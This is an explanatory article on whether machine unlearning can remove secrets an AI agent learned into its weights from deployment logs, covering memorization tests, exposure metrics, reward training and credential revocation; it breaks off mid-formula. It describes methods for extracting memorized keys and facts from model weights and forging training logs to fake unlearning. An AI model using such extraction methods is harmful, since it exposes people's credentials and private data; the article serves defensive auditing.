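# Whether machine unlearning can remove secrets an AI agent learned into its weights during deployment

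## How a secret enters an agent's weights, and what it would mean to take it out

Machine unlearning tries to remove the effect of chosen training data from a trained model. Much of the pressure for it comes from privacy law. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, cites Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which lets people demand the erasure of their personal data. A company that has trained a model on that data may have to remove its effect on the model as well as delete the database record. Early work dealt with classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. Researchers have since extended it to large language models and, more recently, to AI agents, which are language models that can call tools, read files and work through a task in many steps.

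In ordinary work an agent comes across passwords, personal facts and confidential plans, and some developers train their agents further on records of that work. Through this training, the model can learn a secret, meaning a specific piece of private or sensitive information that nobody could guess from general knowledge. Whether anyone can later remove the secret, or can only keep the model from saying it, depends on where it ended up and on what counts as removal.

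### Where an agent holds what it has read

An agent can hold a secret in four main places. The prompt is the text the model receives as input at each step, and it is gone once the application discards it. A memory store is a database outside the model from which the agent retrieves text into its prompt. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that a developer trains on top of a frozen model and can later detach. The base weights are the model's main parameters, which all its users share.

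*Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) also lists caches, search indexes, tool states and saved records of past runs as places where a secret can remain, and warns that any of these can put it back after someone has cleaned the model. Databases and caches hold secrets as records, so an operator can delete any copy they find, though finding every copy may be tedious.

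Training on a single sentence changes a great many of the model's base weights by tiny amounts, and the model uses those same weights for everything else it does. The base weights therefore contain no separate record of the sentence to delete. The next round of training then changes the same weights again.

Many deployed agents do not absorb secrets into their weights during use, because those weights do not change. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, treat frozen weights as the usual case because updating them takes training infrastructure, risks damaging the model's existing abilities, and requires new evaluation and safety checks each time. They had agents write short rules into an external memory instead. On a banking benchmark, this raised one model's success rate to 1.6 times the baseline when the agent learned only whether it had succeeded, and to 2.6 times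 when it also received corrections. They work for the company whose memory product they tested. A secret that such an agent picks up stays in the prompt or the memory store, unless a developer later trains a new model on the saved logs.

### Training on use: Cursor's Composer

Some developers do update the weights, and quickly. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI agents, has an in-house coding model called Composer that learns from the people who use it. (The product was renamed Grok Build on 30 November 2026, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*.) *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the process, which uses reinforcement learning (RL), or training by reward. Cursor puts a checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) into service, collects billions of tokens of user interactions with it, and turns users'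 responses into reward signals. It uses these to calculate an adjustment to all the model's weights, tests the adjusted model for regressions, and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours, so Composer can change several times a day. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes the same practice for a later version.

An earlier Cursor post shows the arithmetic. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explained how the company trained Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. In the simplified version, a suggestion earns 0.75 if the user accepts it and −0.25 if the user rejects it, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25, so it pays to suggest only when p is above a quarter. The weights then move in the direction

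∇J = E[ ∇ log π(a | s) · R(s, a) ],

where s is the state of the user's code, a is the suggestion, π(a | s) is the probability that the model makes that suggestion in that state, and R is the reward. Suggestions that earned a positive reward become more probable in the situations where the model made them.

This suggests roughly how a secret could enter the weights. If a password sits in a user's file, it is part of s, and the update does not directly train the model to reproduce it. If the model types the password into a suggestion and the user accepts, the password is part of a, and the update makes the model more likely to type it again. But Jackson and colleagues say their training signal is noisy and needs large batches, so any one session contributes little to an update. All of this is inferred from the method, and neither post includes a report of a secret leaking from a Cursor model.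 The posts do establish that the weights are updated often using user data.

The loop also excludes some customers. According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, the company does not train on the data of customers who turn on a setting called Privacy Mode. If they turn it off, Cursor may store their code, prompts and editor actions and train models on them. The setting is on by default for teams, and administrators can lock it. Jain also wrote in September 2025 that the loop was unusual, since most other providers relied on fixed datasets or paid labellers and released a new model every few months.

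Live secrets have nevertheless turned up in material of this kind. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, from 13 November 2026, describes how an attacker copied a store of agent traces, mostly from 2025, that Cursor had shared with a vendor. The traces came from sessions outside Privacy Mode, and Cursor had permission to train on them. A small number contained unredacted credentials. The attacker took these from the stored files rather than from a model, and Cursor does not say that any of them entered a model's weights. But if a filter misses credentials in training material, a model trained on that material could learn them.

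### Three secrets, and what they let someone do

In a hypothetical example, a company runs its customer-support agent on a model with 8 billion parameters. Every night it fine-tunes the model on the day's logs, training the base weights further so that the model better predicts the logs' text. On day 10 the logs contain three secrets: an API key (a password that lets one program use another's service), an employee's diagnosis, and an unannounced merger. By the time anyone notices, on day 40, the company has run about thirty nightly updates, the first of which trained the secrets into the weights.

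This design is probably more exposed than Cursor's, because fine-tuning on logs trains the model to predict every token in them, including any key a customer pasted into a ticket.

Revoking the agent's access to the ticket system, which may be the company's first thought on day 40, would stop the agent from reading the tickets again. It would not remove the secret from the agent's weights, so the agent could still repeat it without opening a ticket. Xu and colleagues make the same distinction more generally: revoking a tool, deleting a record and changing an answer each alter a different part of the system, and each needs its own test.

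What someone can do with a secret left in the weights depends on the secret. The key lets its holder use any system that accepts it. In the Cursor incident, the attacker used credentials from the traces to reach some of the company's software services and found more credentials there. The attacker then used one stolen credential to place a malicious extension in the cache behind Cursor's marketplace, where up to 5,000 users may have received it. Someone who learns a person's diagnosis can use it against them, and someone who learns of an unannounced merger can make money by trading on it. The holder might be a user who coaxes the secret out of the agent, a thief with a copy of the weights, or the agent itself, if it still has tools on which the key works. Every copy of the checkpoint contains the secret, including copies that the company has forgotten about.

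### Removal and suppression

The term "unlearning" is used for both suppression, where the weights still encode the secret but the model no longer outputs it under ordinary use, and removal, where the weights no longer carry information about it. Ren and colleagues classify existing methods by which outcome their designers intended. They suggest that complying with data-protection law may require removal, while a filter for harmful knowledge may need only suppression. However, they also review findings that many methods intended to remove information end up suppressing it instead.

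Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give removal an exact form. Take a question about the secret and let Y be its answer. Let θ be the weights after training and U the unlearning procedure, so that U(θ) is the model that comes out at the end. The procedure has removed the information if and only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0.

The left side is the mutual information between the final weights and the answer Y. It measures, in bits, how much seeing the weights reduces a person's uncertainty about Y. If it is zero, a different answer would not have changed the weights in any predictable way, though they may still vary by chance from one training run to the next.

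The merger can serve as a worked example if we reduce the secret to a yes-or-no question, whether the company is about to merge with its largest competitor. Suppose outsiders think both answers are equally likely, so their initial uncertainty is one bit. Imagine two versions of day 10 that differ only in the answer recorded in the logs. In both, the company keeps training the agent until day 40 and then applies unlearning. An examiner receives the final weights from one version, without being told which, and may do anything with them.

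If the examiner can always tell the two versions of the model apart, the mutual information is one bit and the procedure has removed nothing, even if both versions decline to discuss mergers. If the examiner is right 90% of the time, equally often for yes and for no, the guess carries 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, where 0.47 is the uncertainty left after the guess. The weights hold at least that much, and perhaps more, since a better examiner might do better. If the examiner does no better than chance, the secret may have been removed, but the result doesn't prove it.

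The definition also shows why training the model to give the false answer is a bad way to unlearn a secret. If the model says no when the truth is yes, and yes when it is no, anybody who knows about the trick can recover the full bit by reversing the answer. Training the model to refuse whatever the truth is would at least add no new signal.

A random API key of 32 hexadecimal characters contains 128 bits. If an unlearning procedure leaves half of the characters recoverable from the weights, 64 bits remain. The definition is harder to apply to the diagnosis, because Deeb and Roger restrict it to answers that are practically impossible to guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If other logs mention the employee's diet and clinic appointments, a model might infer the illness without having been trained on the diagnosis. The mutual information would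 then stay above zero even if every sentence stating the diagnosis were gone.

Nobody can compute this number for the support agent, because the definition compares histories and only one of them happened. Testers instead attack the weights they have, and a successful attack shows that information remains.

### The retrained reference model

The older definition of success compares the model with what it would have been without the data. The forget set is the data whose influence should be removed, and the retain set is the data whose influence should stay. To make a retrained reference model, the developer repeats the original training on the retain set alone. Exact unlearning produces the weights that this retraining would have produced or, since training involves chance, a draw from the same distribution. Xu and colleagues stress that the distributions over the weights must be equal, so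 agreement on a finite list of prompts is not enough. Approximate unlearning changes the trained weights so that the model behaves as if it had not seen the forget set. It takes less compute than retraining, and most unlearning methods for language models are approximate.

Exact unlearning implies removal if nothing in the retain set depends on Y. In that case, the reference model has the same distribution whether the answer is yes or no, so weights drawn from that distribution cannot help anyone guess the answer, and the mutual information is zero. But removal does not imply exact unlearning. Overwriting all 8 billion numbers with noise would also bring the mutual information to zero, but it would destroy the agent. The reference model therefore also serves as the standard for what should survive.

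The condition is easy to break. If two salespeople discussed the merger on day 12 and nobody put that log into the forget set, the reference model would learn about the merger too, and the company could carry out exact unlearning correctly and still leave the secret in the model's weights. Xu and colleagues warn that a convenient forget set can omit records that contributed. An agent's reference model is also somewhat hypothetical. An agent that had never seen the key might have answered differently on day 11, and its logs, which became its training data, would have differed from then on. Xu and colleagues propose replaying the history without the offending event and holding other inputs fixed where feasible.

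Ren and colleagues instead define the goal as finding a model whose output distribution is as close as possible to that of the reference. Under this definition, a method need not change the weights, since an added instruction in the prompt can shift the outputs. That is a reasonable aim for a product, but it counts suppression as success. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) also turns to outputs, because definitions tied to a retrained model are generally not auditable when the auditor does not have that model. The paper substitutes a statistical test of independence that an auditor can run on outputs. A model that still contains the secret but has learned not to output it might do well on such a test.

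### Why matching weights prove little

Different data can lead to the same weights. For this reason, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that a company establishes almost nothing by showing that training without the secret could have produced its weights.

Thudi and colleagues base their argument on how training works. At each step, the algorithm takes a small batch of examples, computes the change in the weights that would reduce the error on each, and applies the average. Because only the average reaches the weights, a different batch may change them in nearly the same way. They compare a model to a castle built from Lego blocks borrowed from friends. If one friend wants a block back, a builder who has an identical block from someone else could claim that the castle had contained that one all along. A builder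 who is good with paint could make the same claim without an identical block, by painting another one to match.

A model owner can make it look as if an unwanted example was never used in training by forging the training log, which records every checkpoint and every batch. For each step that used the example, the owner finds a batch without it that gives nearly the same update, and writes that batch into the log instead. The checkpoints are unchanged, but the log now describes a plausible training run in which the example never appeared. By a definition based only on weights, the model has therefore unlearned the example.

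Thudi and colleagues prove that such substitutes exist under fairly general conditions. If σ² is the total variance of the update from a single random example, then the average update over a batch of b independent examples lies ε or more from its expected value with probability at most σ²/(bε²). Two large batches drawn from the same source will therefore probably give close to the same update. They also tested this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, drawing random batches from the data without the target example and keeping the one whose update came closest to the original. With batches of 1,000 the mismatch was around 10⁻⁶, and it stayed below 10⁻⁴ when they drew from only 1,000 examples, a sixtieth of the dataset. They conclude that unlearning is well defined only for algorithms, and that the only claim an owner can submit to an audit is that they ran a particular procedure.

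Others have since disputed how much of a threat forging is in practice. Rerunning a training step on different hardware gives slightly different numbers, because computers round off and the order of additions varies. To go unnoticed, a forgery's error must be no larger than this noise. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured the noise for several kinds of network, including transformers (the type behind language models) trained on text, and found that the errors of existing forgeries were often several orders of magnitude larger. A verifier who sets the tolerance at the level of ordinary noise would catch those forgeries. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) adds the theoretical result that, as the permitted error gets smaller, the share of possible data that could forge a given update shrinks as a power of that error.

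These replies weaken the attack more than they weaken Thudi and colleagues' argument for auditing the procedure, because they assume a verifier who can rerun the steps from a complete log, and such a verifier is already auditing the procedure. Someone who has only the model's final weights still cannot tell which data it was trained on.

The support company's question is also narrower than theirs. The company wants to know whether anyone can extract the key from the weights, and the exact list of batches matters less. Many similar images could stand in for a handwritten seven, but nothing could stand in for a random key, so a batch without the key is unlikely to push the model towards that particular string. Forging the steps that taught the model the key should therefore be harder than forging the steps for a digit, though none of these experiments tried it. Closeness to a reference model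 is also weak evidence that the key is gone. A 128-bit key is tiny compared with 8 billion parameters, so two sets of weights could be very close by any overall measure of distance even if the key can be extracted from only one of them.

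## Finding out whether the secret is in the weights

On day 40 the company knows its logs contained the three secrets, but not whether the agent learned them. Models fail to memorize much of what they train on, and they forget some of what they do memorize. The company has to work out which sets of weights could hold the secrets, then test those weights.

### From the log to the checkpoints

A search of the raw logs finds the records that contain the key, but a filter or deduplication step may have dropped some of them before training. The company should therefore also search the training data in the form the model received. Training programs often join documents end to end and cut the result into sequences of equal length. A cut can split a key, and a search for the whole key would then miss it.

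If the training program saved the order of its data, the company can find the exact batch. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) built a set of open models for studying memorization and kept this order fixed, so anyone can look up what a model saw at a given step. They also released TokenSmith, a tool for viewing, sampling and editing training data after it has been converted into tokens (the word fragments that models process). Without such records, the company can still say that the key entered the weights on the night of day 10, which is precise enough because it saves one checkpoint a night.

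Every later checkpoint descends from that night's, so about thirty checkpoints may contain the secret, as may their backups and any models fine-tuned from them. Lin, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents*, point out that deleting a source record doesn't delete what was derived from it, which can be hard to find if lineage records are missing. Their evidence comes mostly from memory stores, and *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) says tracing is much easier there than in weights.

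The list should also include distilled models, which are models trained on the agent's outputs. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Extracting alignment data in open models* that open models often reproduce their own fine-tuning data, exactly or nearly so. They generated about 930,000 examples from such a model and fine-tuned a base model on them. On most of eight benchmarks, it performed about as well as a model trained on the original data. They conclude that distilling a model partly means training on its training data. Whether a particular key passes from the agent to a distilled model probably depends on whether the agent ever wrote it out, so the company should search the distillation data for it too.

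### Comparing with the clean checkpoint

The clean checkpoint, saved after the night of day 9, is useful as a control because a model can produce the right text without having memorized it. Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, give the example of a line of code that begins "range(10", which any competent model will finish with a closing bracket. They therefore count a training example as memorized only if the trained model completes it and a control model, which never saw it, does not. A completion counts as a match if its edit distance from the original (the number of character changes needed to turn one into the other) is at most a tenth of the length. Ideally each example would have its own control model, trained on everything else, but that would mean training too many models, so they used one fixed control for all the examples.

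The support agent's day-9 checkpoint can be the control. The company gives it and the day-40 checkpoint the part of the ticket that came before the key. If only the day-40 model continues with the key, the agent has memorized it. If neither does, the day-40 model may still have memorized the key, which could be its second or thousandth most likely continuation.

The next check is the probability that each model gives to the key, usually expressed as a loss, which is lower when the probability is higher. A fall in loss between day 9 and day 40 is only weak evidence that the key is in the weights. In *Forget to Flourish*, Rashid, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning lowered the loss both on the training texts and on similar texts the model had never seen, and the two groups remained hard to tell apart. The agent may have learned only what tickets with keys in them generally look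 like. A better test is to compare the loss on the real key with the loss on other keys that could have appeared in its place.

### Exposure

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, turned that comparison into a standard measure. They plant a canary, which is a random string such as "The random number is 281265017", in the training data. After training, they list every string that could have filled the same slot, in order of the probability the model gives it. The canary's position in the list is its rank, and its exposure is

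exposure = log₂(number of possible strings) − log₂(rank).

Suppose an API key could be any of a billion strings. If the model ranks the true key first, the key's exposure is log₂(10⁹) − log₂(1), or about 30 bits, and an attacker who tries keys in the model's order succeeds on the first attempt. At rank 1,000 the exposure is about 20 bits, and a program can still easily make a thousand attempts unless the service limits them. At rank 500 million the exposure is about 1 bit, which is the median for a string the model has never seen.

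A random key that the model has not seen is equally likely to fall anywhere in the list, so its chance of reaching an exposure of e bits or more is about 2⁻ᵉ, or one in a thousand for 10 bits. An exposure of 20 bits would therefore be very strong evidence that the agent had learned something about the key, even if the company never saw the agent print it.

An ordinary user may never come across a secret that has high exposure. In one of Carlini and colleagues' experiments, the canary had rank 1 and began with 2, but the model's most likely first digit was 0. Someone who let the model write freely would have got the first digit wrong, even though the whole number could be found by comparing probabilities.

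Real keys have far more than a billion possibilities. There are 2¹²⁸ strings of 32 hexadecimal characters, too many to list, so the exposure has to be estimated. One way is to draw random keys and count how many the model ranks above the real one. If there are none in a million, the exposure is probably around 20 bits or more, but the sample is too small to measure how much more. The other way is to fit a smooth curve to the scores of the sampled keys and calculate how much of it lies beyond the real key's score. Carlini and colleagues used a skewed bell curve and found that it matched their data closely.

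A developer can also plant canaries in advance to measure how readily a training process memorizes. Carlini and colleagues did this for Smart Compose, Gmail's sentence-completion feature, which Google trained on billions of word sequences. Canaries that appeared once showed no sign of memorization, and even 10,000 copies raised the exposure only to about 10 bits. A translation model trained on 100,000 sentence pairs reached about the same level after a single copy and had fully memorized the canary after four. One night of support logs is probably closer in size to the translation data. If the company planted no canaries before day 10, it can add some to the day-10 logs and rerun that night's training from the clean checkpoint.

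Exposure also changes during training. When Carlini and colleagues measured it after every batch, it jumped after the batch that contained the canary, then tended to fall until the canary appeared again. The company should therefore test the day-10 checkpoint as well as the current one. Someone could extract a key from a day-11 copy in a forgotten backup even if they could no longer extract it from the day-40 agent.

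### Diagnoses and mergers

Exposure works for keys because they are random and have only one correct spelling. A diagnosis has neither property. Some illnesses are much more common than others, so a model that was never trained on data about the employee will still rank diabetes high. The agent could also reveal the illness by naming a drug or describing the symptoms.

The exact wording of the training text may not matter much either. Wei and colleagues trained some of their models on paraphrases of invented biographies instead of exact copies, and the personal details were still recoverable. With many repetitions, the larger model trained on paraphrases was better than its exact-copy counterpart at supplying a detail when given only the person's name.

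One suitable test, which Wei and colleagues use for several kinds of text, is to measure the model's loss on a set of possible answers and find which is lowest. The company could write "the employee has ..." in a dozen ways, complete each with twenty illnesses, and measure the loss on both the clean checkpoint and the day-40 checkpoint. If the true illness gets 5% of the probability from the clean checkpoint and 80% from the day-40 checkpoint, its probability has risen sixteenfold, or by 4 bits. The company should then repeat the test with employees whose health does not appear in the logs. If the probability of the same illness rises for them too, the agent has learned that the illness comes up in support tickets and may have learned nothing about this employee. For the merger, the alternatives would be other companies in the industry.

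To search the agent's free output for a leaked fact, the company needs something looser than string matching. Barbero and colleagues compared generated texts with training data using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. By their conservative estimate, string matching would have missed at least nine-tenths of what the embeddings found. In one example, the model reproduced a maths question but changed the wrong answers among its options. The two versions scored 0.70 on string similarity, below the usual cut-off of 0.9, and 0.99 on embeddings. This tolerance is a drawback when looking for a specific secret, since two sentences that differ only in the illness they name might score almost as high. Embeddings can narrow down which outputs to read, but a person or another model still has to check whether they contain the secret.

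### What decides whether a secret sticks

The best controlled evidence comes from Hubble's eight core models, which have 1 or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. Each combination of model size and token count has a standard version and a version whose training data also contained passages, biographies and test questions, each inserted between 1 and 256 times. Wei and colleagues chose at random which texts to insert and how often, so differences in memorization must come from the insertions.

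Repetition mattered a great deal. After training on 16 copies of a biography, the 8-billion-parameter model with the smaller corpus could fill in missing details almost perfectly if the attacker already knew most of the biography. Accuracy was much lower when the attacker knew only the name. For the model with the larger corpus, Wei and colleagues also ran membership tests, which are used to detect whether a text was in the training data. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 means perfect separation. On biographies, the best test scored 0.57 after one copy, 0.90 after 16 and 1.0 after 64.

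The same number of copies left a weaker trace in a corpus of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion. The larger models memorized from fewer copies than the smaller ones.

When a text appeared in training also had a strong effect. In a separate set of 1-billion-parameter models, texts inserted only during the first quarter of training had faded by the end, while texts inserted only during the last quarter were easier to extract than those spread throughout. This gives the company some hope, since thirty nights of training have followed day 10. But the Hubble models trained on another 75 billion tokens after the first quarter, and thirty nights of support logs are likely to be a tiny fraction of that. Later logs may also have repeated the secret. Wei and colleagues describe their tests as lower bounds, so a better method may still recover a text that seems to have faded.

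Fine-tuning through an adapter seems to reduce memorization without preventing it. Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, found much less memorization with LoRA, the usual kind of adapter, than with full fine-tuning. However, *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (2025) points out that they used GPT-2, which is old and small. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) reports that memorization increases with the adapter's rank, which sets how many parameters it has, but that the increases get smaller at higher ranks.

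Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *How LoRA Remembers*, measured how much an adapter can hold when the aim is to memorize. Over most of the range they tested, the reduction in loss followed

ΔL = C · r^α · ℓ^(−β) + b,

where r is the rank, ℓ is the length of the text, and C, α, β and b are constants fitted to the data. Higher ranks reduce the loss more, and longer texts are harder to store. When they taught a phone book to Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary fine-tuning at rank 1 let the model recite 0.5% of the numbers exactly, and rank 64 raised this to 59%. Qwen3-8B went from 2% to 100%. An adapter can therefore hold a great many secrets, although a key that passes through training once gets far less practice than these phone numbers did.

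Xu, Hong and colleagues also explain why a low average loss can be misleading. A model that always picks its most likely next token is certain to recite a text if every correct token has a probability above one half, because no other token can be more likely. But a single token below that threshold can make it fail. Suppose a key has 20 tokens, 19 with probability 0.99 and one with probability 0.3, where a wrong token has probability 0.4. The average loss is about 0.07, which suggests excellent recall, but the model gets the key wrong every time. An attacker who tries the model's second choice at one position at a time will still find the key within 20 attempts. The company should therefore look at the probability of each token, because neither the average loss nor a failed recital is enough to tell whether the secret is in the weights.

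### Agents trained on rewards

Training on rewards, as with Cursor's Composer, appears to make a large difference to what an agent memorizes.

Pappu and colleagues studied memorization in the three stages of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A developer fine-tunes a model on examples, trains a second model (the reward model) to predict which outputs people prefer, and then trains the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. When they fine-tuned a 1.8-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemini directly on a set of code examples, it memorized 17.6% of them. When they used the same examples to train the reward model instead, the final model memorized 0.9%. For invented file paths containing people's names, the rate was 50% with direct fine-tuning and zero when the paths were used only to train the reward model. The model also memorized fewer than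 0.5% of the prompts used in the final stage after 70 passes through them.

The formula for training updates may explain this. An update that makes a token more likely raises that token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gave it. When the support agent's nightly training reaches a key in a customer's message, the model can't predict the key, so p is small and the increase is large. An agent trained on rewards learns only from what it writes itself. It will practically never write a random key by chance, so it has to copy the key from its context. Copying is easy for a language model, so p is close to 1 and the increase is small. An accepted suggestion that contains a password should therefore teach the model much less about the password than a log containing it would. This is only an inference from the formula, and none of these experiments measured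 it.

Barbero and colleagues found some evidence on the other side. They prompted Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 7-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning on maths problems, with only the text that normally precedes a user's question, and it reproduced some of its training questions word for word. Training had made many of the questions more likely, in some cases raising their probability from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. The researchers had not expected this and don't know the mechanism. Their result does not necessarily conflict with that of Pappu and colleagues, since a probability of 10⁻⁵ is still low and most of the questions may be unrecoverable, but it does mean that reward training can't be assumed to be safe.

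Memorization also depends on the training algorithm. Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs. With one such method, Pappu and colleagues found that models memorized 18 to 20% of the code examples, about as much as with direct fine-tuning, but under 1% of the file paths. An agent that learns from users' choices in this way may carry much of the memorization risk of one trained on logs.

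Reward training also does not reliably remove what a model memorized at an earlier stage. Of the code examples that Pappu and colleagues' model had memorized in fine-tuning, 43 to 47% remained memorized after reinforcement learning. Reward training may even make old secrets easier to extract. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, rewarded models for answering about a thousand obscure factual questions, none of which involved an email address. They then asked for the addresses of 200 employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company whose emails are public, excluding addresses that followed an obvious pattern. DeepSeek-V3.1 recalled 15.5% before the training and 37% at its best checkpoint afterwards. Recall of 100 made-up addresses stayed at zero, so the models were not just guessing more freely. DeepSeek's refusal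 rate did not change, so checking refusals would have missed the problem. A developer who finds no trace of a secret should test again after each round of reward training.

Random canaries are less useful for these agents. *Behavioral Canaries* (Chen, Yuan and Kairouz, 2026) argues that reinforcement learning mostly changes how a model behaves, so its method plants a habit instead of a string. The method puts a rare marker in some documents and gives good feedback when the answer contains an odd flourish, such as a row of emojis. If the developer trains on those documents, the marker should make the flourish more likely. With markers in 1% of the training data, this caught 67% of the models that had trained on the documents, at a false-alarm rate of 10%. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (Wei, Cong and colleagues, 2025) instead compares a model with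 its checkpoint from before reinforcement learning, looking for prompts on which its success rate or behaviour has shifted. Both methods can indicate that a kind of data was used in training, but not whether a password in that data can be recovered.

### Facts that no single record states

So far the company has been looking for records that contain the secret, but a model can also work out a fact that none of its training documents states. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and places identified only by codes such as "City 50337". They used about 5,000 examples for each coded place and left out every known city within 2,000 kilometres of it. The model could then identify City 50337 as Paris and answer questions about its country and local food, without writing out any reasoning and with none of the distances in its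 prompt.

The company might delete the one ticket that names the merger and leave dozens that hint at it, such as a request for a shared data room, a lawyer who needs access to both firms' systems, or a freeze on hiring in departments that overlap. The forget set may have to include all of these. It is hard to say how likely the agent is to combine them. Treutlein and colleagues gave their model thousands of consistent clues and still found its ability to combine them unreliable, especially in smaller models and for complicated facts. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task where they compared the two, so the risk probably grows with the model's ability. The Hubble models include a case closer to the support agent's size. Wei, Godbole and colleagues inserted chats with randomly assigned usernames into the training data, and gave the models a description of one participant and ten usernames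 to choose from. At best, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 64 copies of each chat picked the right username 34% of the time, against 10% for guessing.

The company can check a proposed forget set by removing it from the logs, training a copy of the clean checkpoint on the rest, and running the multiple-choice test for the merger. If the copy favours the true partner more than the clean checkpoint does, the remaining logs still contain some of the hints. The diagnosis needs the same check. The key is a random string, which can't be inferred from hints, so it needs the check only if someone pasted it in pieces.

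## First steps: making the secret worthless, or blocking it

Tests for memorization may take days, but the company can act before the results arrive. Within hours, and without changing the weights, it can try to make each secret worthless to anyone who extracts it, or to stop the agent from answering questions about it. It should also pause the nightly training, because staff will now be discussing the three secrets, and the agent would learn from any discussion that reaches its logs.

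The three secrets differ in whether they can be made worthless. The key's owner can revoke it and issue a new one, so the old one no longer works. The merger stops being sensitive once the two firms announce it. The diagnosis stays sensitive for as long as someone could use it against the employee, which may be for life.

### Revoking the key

Software developers have long had a similar problem with GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. A project's history keeps every earlier version of its files, so a password that someone saved by mistake remains there after they delete it from the current version. The first step in GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* is to revoke or replace the secret. GitHub adds that this may be enough, and that rewriting the history to delete the secret may not be worth the trouble. The same reasoning applies to weights, where deletion is harder.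 A revoked key is still in the agent, so the company has removed nothing by Deeb and Roger's definition, but the key no longer works for anyone who extracts it.

Many owners remove an exposed credential from their web pages without revoking it. In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) scanned about 10 million websites and found 1,748 working credentials, which had been public for 12 months on average. They emailed the owners and then checked daily. Within two weeks, the number of credentials visible on the pages fell from 1,405 to 706, but the number that still worked fell only from 1,175 to 865. (The starting totals differ, probably because some services blocked the researchers' checks.) After 172 days, 660 still worked, and the number on the pages had risen back to 1,019, probably because developers had accidentally restored some. A company that starts editing weights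 before revoking the key would be making the same mistake as the owners who left their credentials active.

GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, reports even slower progress in *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026). It found that 64% of the valid secrets it detected in 2022 still worked four years later. The figure for those detected in 2025 was 77%. GitGuardian attributes this to teams' fear of outages, since replacing a key can break any program that still relies on the old one.

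Even a well-equipped organization may need days to invalidate leaked credentials. In May 2026 CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, learned that a contractor had put its cloud keys in a public repository, where they had been for almost six months. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that CISA took more than 48 hours after the warning to invalidate them. CISA blamed the complexity of its systems and their connections to partners. It replaced every credential in the environments that the contractor had administered, including those that had not leaked. It also searched its logs and found that nobody had used the leaked credentials outside its own systems.

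The support company should search the key's usage logs from day 10 onwards, since anyone could have extracted the key from the agent after that night's training. CISA (2025), in guidance on a suspected breach of an older Oracle cloud service, advises checking whether the affected users have other credentials at risk, such as API keys and shared accounts. That check is relevant here because someone who pasted one key into a ticket may well have pasted another.

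If the key belongs to a customer, the company can't revoke it itself, so it has to persuade the customer to revoke it and should ask for confirmation that the old key now fails. Demir and colleagues tested keys with harmless requests, such as one to Amazon's cloud that returns only the key's account number.

The replacement secret needs to be random. Dylan Ayrey of Truffle Security found that the database passwords in the CISA leak all followed one pattern, which made the production password guessable. An agent that had learned such an old password could help an attacker guess the new one.

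Revoking a secret isn't always enough. GitGuardian notes that people reuse some passwords and login keys in so many places that nobody can guarantee they are revoked everywhere. Removing the exposed copy is then urgent too, and for the support agent that copy is in the weights.

### Secrets that nobody can revoke

If the two firms plan to announce the merger on day 60, the company has to stop the agent from revealing it for twenty days. After that, the company will probably want the agent to answer customers' questions about the merger. Some details, such as the highest price the company was willing to pay, may stay confidential for longer. If the talks fail, everything about the merger may have to stay confidential for longer.

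The diagnosis has no such date, and the employee may have a legal right to its erasure. France's data-protection regulator, the CNIL, has issued recommendations on personal data in AI models. PPC Land's *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR* reports that a developer may retrain periodically, so that one retraining handles many requests. Where retraining would be disproportionate, the developer must put robust filters or other measures on the system's outputs. CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* adds that people should be told when their data cannot be erased from the model. The regulator treats a filter as a fallback, but for the support company it is also the quickest protection available for both the merger and the diagnosis.

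### How CURaTE blocks a question

*CURaTE* (Bae, Lee and Yang, 2026) describes a filter that works at inference time, while people are using the model. The filter mainly relies on a sentence embedder, a small model of about 109 million parameters that turns each sentence into an embedding. The embedder is trained before the agent goes into service, so its training doesn't require the secrets it will later protect.

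The training data starts with 6,000 questions from a public dataset. For each question, a language model writes a paraphrase with the same answer and a look-alike with a different answer. If the question were "Which illness does Maria have?", the paraphrase might be "What is Maria's diagnosis?" and the look-alike "Which illness does Maria research?" The language model then writes a second look-alike, based on the paraphrase. This gives 18,000 labelled pairs. Apart from a constant factor, each pair adds

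y · d² + (1 − y) · max(0, 0.5 − d)²

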